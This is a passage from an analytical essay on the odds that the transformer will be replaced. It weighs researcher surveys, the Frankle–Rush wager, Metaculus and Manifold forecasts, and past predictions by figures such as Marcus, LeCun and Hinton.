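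A laboratory could test for that much earlier by training a well-tuned hybrid and the new design on the same data at three compute budgets, say 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, and publishing both models. A constant 1.5-fold saving in compute would make the new layers another component worth adding to existing designs. If the saving instead grew from 2-fold to 3-fold to 4.5-fold, and the trend held, it would reach about 15-fold at 10²⁶ operations. A competitor would then struggle to justify staying with attention, whatever it had already spent on hardware and software.

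## What surveys, wagers and markets forecast

No published comparison shows a new architecture with a widening lead over the transformer, so estimates of the odds of a replacement rely on opinion. Researchers have answered surveys, two of them have made a wager, and forecasters on two websites have put percentages on the wager's outcome.

### What 76 percent of researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 researchers. For the report, AAAI (2025) also surveyed its community and received 475 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. In the best-known result, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI,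 as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported.

That percentage may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. A little over 55 percent answered those on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If only 31 percent had answered the AGI question, that would be about 147 people, and the majority would still be clear despite a sampling error of about seven percentage points. The self-selection matters more than the sampling error. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 79 percent said the topic was relevant to their own research, so they were a poor cross-section of the field.

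News reports then changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as being about scaling up large language models, while TechSpot described it as adding more computing power and data to current models. The original question covered all current approaches to AI, but was only about scaling them up. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end would answer "unlikely", but so would someone who expects transformers to reach AGI once developers add a better memory, because that is more than scaling. Only the first expects a replacement. The survey also predates GPT-5 and later models.

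AAAI also asked what share of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules, as Marcus recommends. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half, and 24.8 percent said three-quarters or more. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of members didn't think neural networks alone would be enough. But it's unclear how to measure such a share. For example, AlphaProof, which combines a neural network with a program that checks proofs, could count as half symbolic or as a neural network with a tool.

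Other large surveys have concentrated on when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, which doesn't indicate whether it will use a transformer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts that 296 machine-learning researchers made in 2019 and early 2020. Together, these gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a larger group in 2023, and the year for a 50 percent chance was 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

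### Choosing the method in 2012

An older survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), did cover methods. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent questionnaires to about 550 people from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, the Greek AI association, and a list of the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies, 29 of them from the most-cited authors. The first question was which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 listed options.

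| Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The first questionnaires went out only weeks after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Today's leading models depend on neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, but each of these was chosen by a minority of respondents. If the three choices had been independent, about 5 percent of respondents would have chosen all three (0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355). The true share was probably higher, because respondents who believed in neural networks had good reason to choose the other two as well.

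This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks. The percentages add up to about 474, so the average respondent chose nearly five options, and choosing any one of them showed little confidence in it. Müller and Bostrom call the list "an eclectic mix" and say they included the question partly to get respondents thinking before asking them for dates. Nobody has yet built the machine they described, so cognitive science may still prove essential. The third of respondents who chose unknown methods were also partly right, since the transformer did not appear until more than four years later.

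Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the methods people chose and the dates they gave. A simple model shows how the two questions can come apart. Suppose current methods have a constant chance a of reaching AGI in any short period, and some replacement has a chance b of getting there. The probability that current methods get there first is

a / (a + b),

while the average wait for AGI is 1/(a + b). With a at 4 percent a year and b at 8 percent, current methods win a third of the time and the average wait is a little over eight years. If both rates double, the wait halves but the odds between the methods stay the same. A survey that asks only for a date can estimate the sum of the two rates, but not how it divides between them.

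### A wager over "Transformer-like"

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Their proposition appears in *Is attention all you need?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold.

Frankle, who was chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML when they made the bet, says yes, and Rush, a researcher at Cornell, says no. The proposition concerns most benchmarks, so Rush would not win if an attention-free model led on only a few.

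The proposition does not define "Transformer-like", so it is unclear whether hybrids count. One trader asked about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Another replied that he had spoken to Rush, who would count such a model as long as its experts were transformers. A third asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but nobody gave a clear ruling.

Whether Kimi K3 counts as a transformer depends on the answer. Ordinary attention makes up 24 of its 93 layers, so a strict judge could say that it is mostly something else. A different market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts any model that passes information between tokens mainly through attention layers. Its definition of attention includes linear attention, a family of fixed-memory methods that Moonshot says includes its Kimi Delta Attention. By that rule, all of K3's layers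 count and it is a transformer. Mamba-2 is closely related to linear attention mathematically, so a generous judge might accept even a model with no ordinary attention, which would leave Rush almost no chance of winning, whatever researchers invented.

The wager is still open. No published attention-free model performs near the top on general language tasks, which favours Frankle, but secrecy about the leading closed models could make the wager hard to settle.

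### From 51 to 98 percent

In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland turned the wager into a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On Manifold, traders bet play money on the same proposition. They also bet on whether the most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 will have a transformer-like architecture. The person who wrote that question will decide which model is the most capable.

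| Question | Site | Date | Chance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | Metaculus | 20 October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Same | Metaculus | 22 February and 21 September 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Same | Metaculus | 29 October and 22 November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Same, as the Frankle–Rush wager | Manifold | 17 August 2025 | 56% | about 126 |
| Same, as the Frankle–Rush wager | Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 64% | about 129 |
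| The best public multimodal model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like | Manifold | 29 October 2025 | 63% | about 10 |
| The first AGI is a transformer | Manifold | 1 February 2026 | 51% | – |

The two sites' last forecasts on almost the same question differ by about 34 percentage points, though they are five months apart. Someone who believed the Metaculus figure could have bought "yes" on Manifold at 64 percent and expected to gain about 53 percent in just over eight months (0.98 / 0.64 ≈ 1.53). Traders would probably have closed much of that gap if real money had been at stake, but play money gives them less reason to do so. Some may also have worried about how a judge would treat hybrids.

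Neither figure is a good measure of expert opinion. Nineteen people is a small group, and three newcomers could have produced much of the rise from 90 to 98 percent. The reasons people gave are more informative. One trader sold his bet against transformers because he now expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Another, commenting on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, bet on transformers because he doubted that laboratories would risk a large training run on a new design. Both were forecasting what developers would fund, rather than which design would do best with equal funding. The Manifold market's rules also favoured transformers, since its author promised to resolve a close call as "yes".

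Forecasters have paid much less attention to how much data models will need. In October 2024, Metaculus listed a question on whether "high-impact research" on reducing pre-training data would appear before 2026, with a forecast of 65 percent. Kim and colleagues published their estimate of a fivefold saving in data in 2025. Their work would qualify if "high-impact" meant a large measured effect, but perhaps not if it meant adoption by leading laboratories.

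### Old predictions against events

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In it he wrote, more cautiously, that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and he pointed to weak progress in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and progress then sped up. The title was wrong as a forecast of what neural networks could do, most clearly on reasoning, where models went on to solve research-level mathematics problems.

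Other parts of the essay are harder to judge. Much of the progress after GPT-4 seems to have come from later training stages and longer reasoning, so Marcus had some reason to doubt that enlarging GPT-3 would be enough. Models also still make things up, and AAAI's panel wrote in 2025 that most scientists were pessimistic about solving factual accuracy soon.

LeCun made a more specific prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He believed that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so a model trained on text would never learn this, not even "GPT-5000". Within little more than a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun's example had become well known by then, so a model might have read the answer, but even that would contradict his claim that it could not learn this from text at all. His broader view,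 that text is a poor way to learn how to act in the physical world, remains open.

In January 2025, LeCun forecast that language models would last three to five more years. He said that within five years nobody sensible would use them, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". That condition matters because a robot in 2030 might use a language model to understand instructions and a JEPA to plan its movements. LeCun could then claim success if the planner counted as the central component, while his critics could claim that language models had survived.

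Optimists have made bad predictions too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would do better, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, and that Hinton now thought he had spoken too broadly and said he had meant only image analysis. The increase in radiologists doesn't show whether that narrower prediction was wrong, since reading scans is only part of their job.

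Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In spring 2026 the best model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve. Models were far ahead of most people on other tests, but Musk was wrong by the demanding standard of "any single human". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's own merged code. Amodei's forecast was too early for the industry as a whole, but it got the direction of change right.

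These cases are famous because someone was conspicuously wrong or made an unusually bold claim, so they can't show whether sceptics or optimists have the better record. Comparing their records would require a complete list of each person's predictions, with dates and probabilities. The better-known forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2026 is easier to score because it came with numbers.

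### Underestimating progress

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert surveyed is substantially underestimating progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, forecasters also underestimated how soon an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median AI expert expected it in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

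This is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of test scores, but a poor guide to which paradigm will last, because benchmarks score answers regardless of the method that produced them. In 2024, for example, AlphaProof reached the Olympiad's silver-medal standard with formal proofs that software could check. A year later, language models reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose. A forecaster could have been right about the date and wrong about the method, or the other way round.

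Faster progress might also bring a replacement sooner. If AI systems speed up AI research, they could help people find a new way of learning as well as improve the current one. An expert whose forecasts have all been too late should move both dates earlier. In the simple model above, a and b would both rise, and the odds between them would change only if one rose faster than the other.

### Can anyone foresee a paradigm shift?

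In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues write that AI progress is "notoriously difficult" to predict and that true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to foresee. They think the current paradigm could either keep advancing or reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade.

Their claim about paradigm shifts is partly true by definition. They tend to count widely studied ideas as evolutions of the current paradigm, so the ideas left to count as true shifts are mostly ones that few people are working on or that nobody has thought of, and these are bound to be hard to forecast. As the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out about the growth of knowledge in general, a forecaster also can't predict a discovery in full detail without already making it.

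Less detailed forecasts are still possible. Forecasters can use the transformer's age to estimate rough odds that something will replace it, without naming the successor. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that the successor will make good use of growing computation. That rules out very little, but in 2012 it would have given someone a reason to choose neural networks, hardware and data over hand-built cognitive architectures.

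Once a candidate to replace today's models exists, forecasters can test it instead of guessing what it will be. The transformer appeared in 2017, and in 2020 GPT-3 showed what a very large one could do. In between, an observer could have compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes and seen the gap widen. A future design may give less warning, because laboratories already have the computing power to scale it up and a company might keep its first results secret. Even so, a published comparison of a new design with transformers at three sizes should change forecasts much more than another survey of whether researchers expect a new paradigm.
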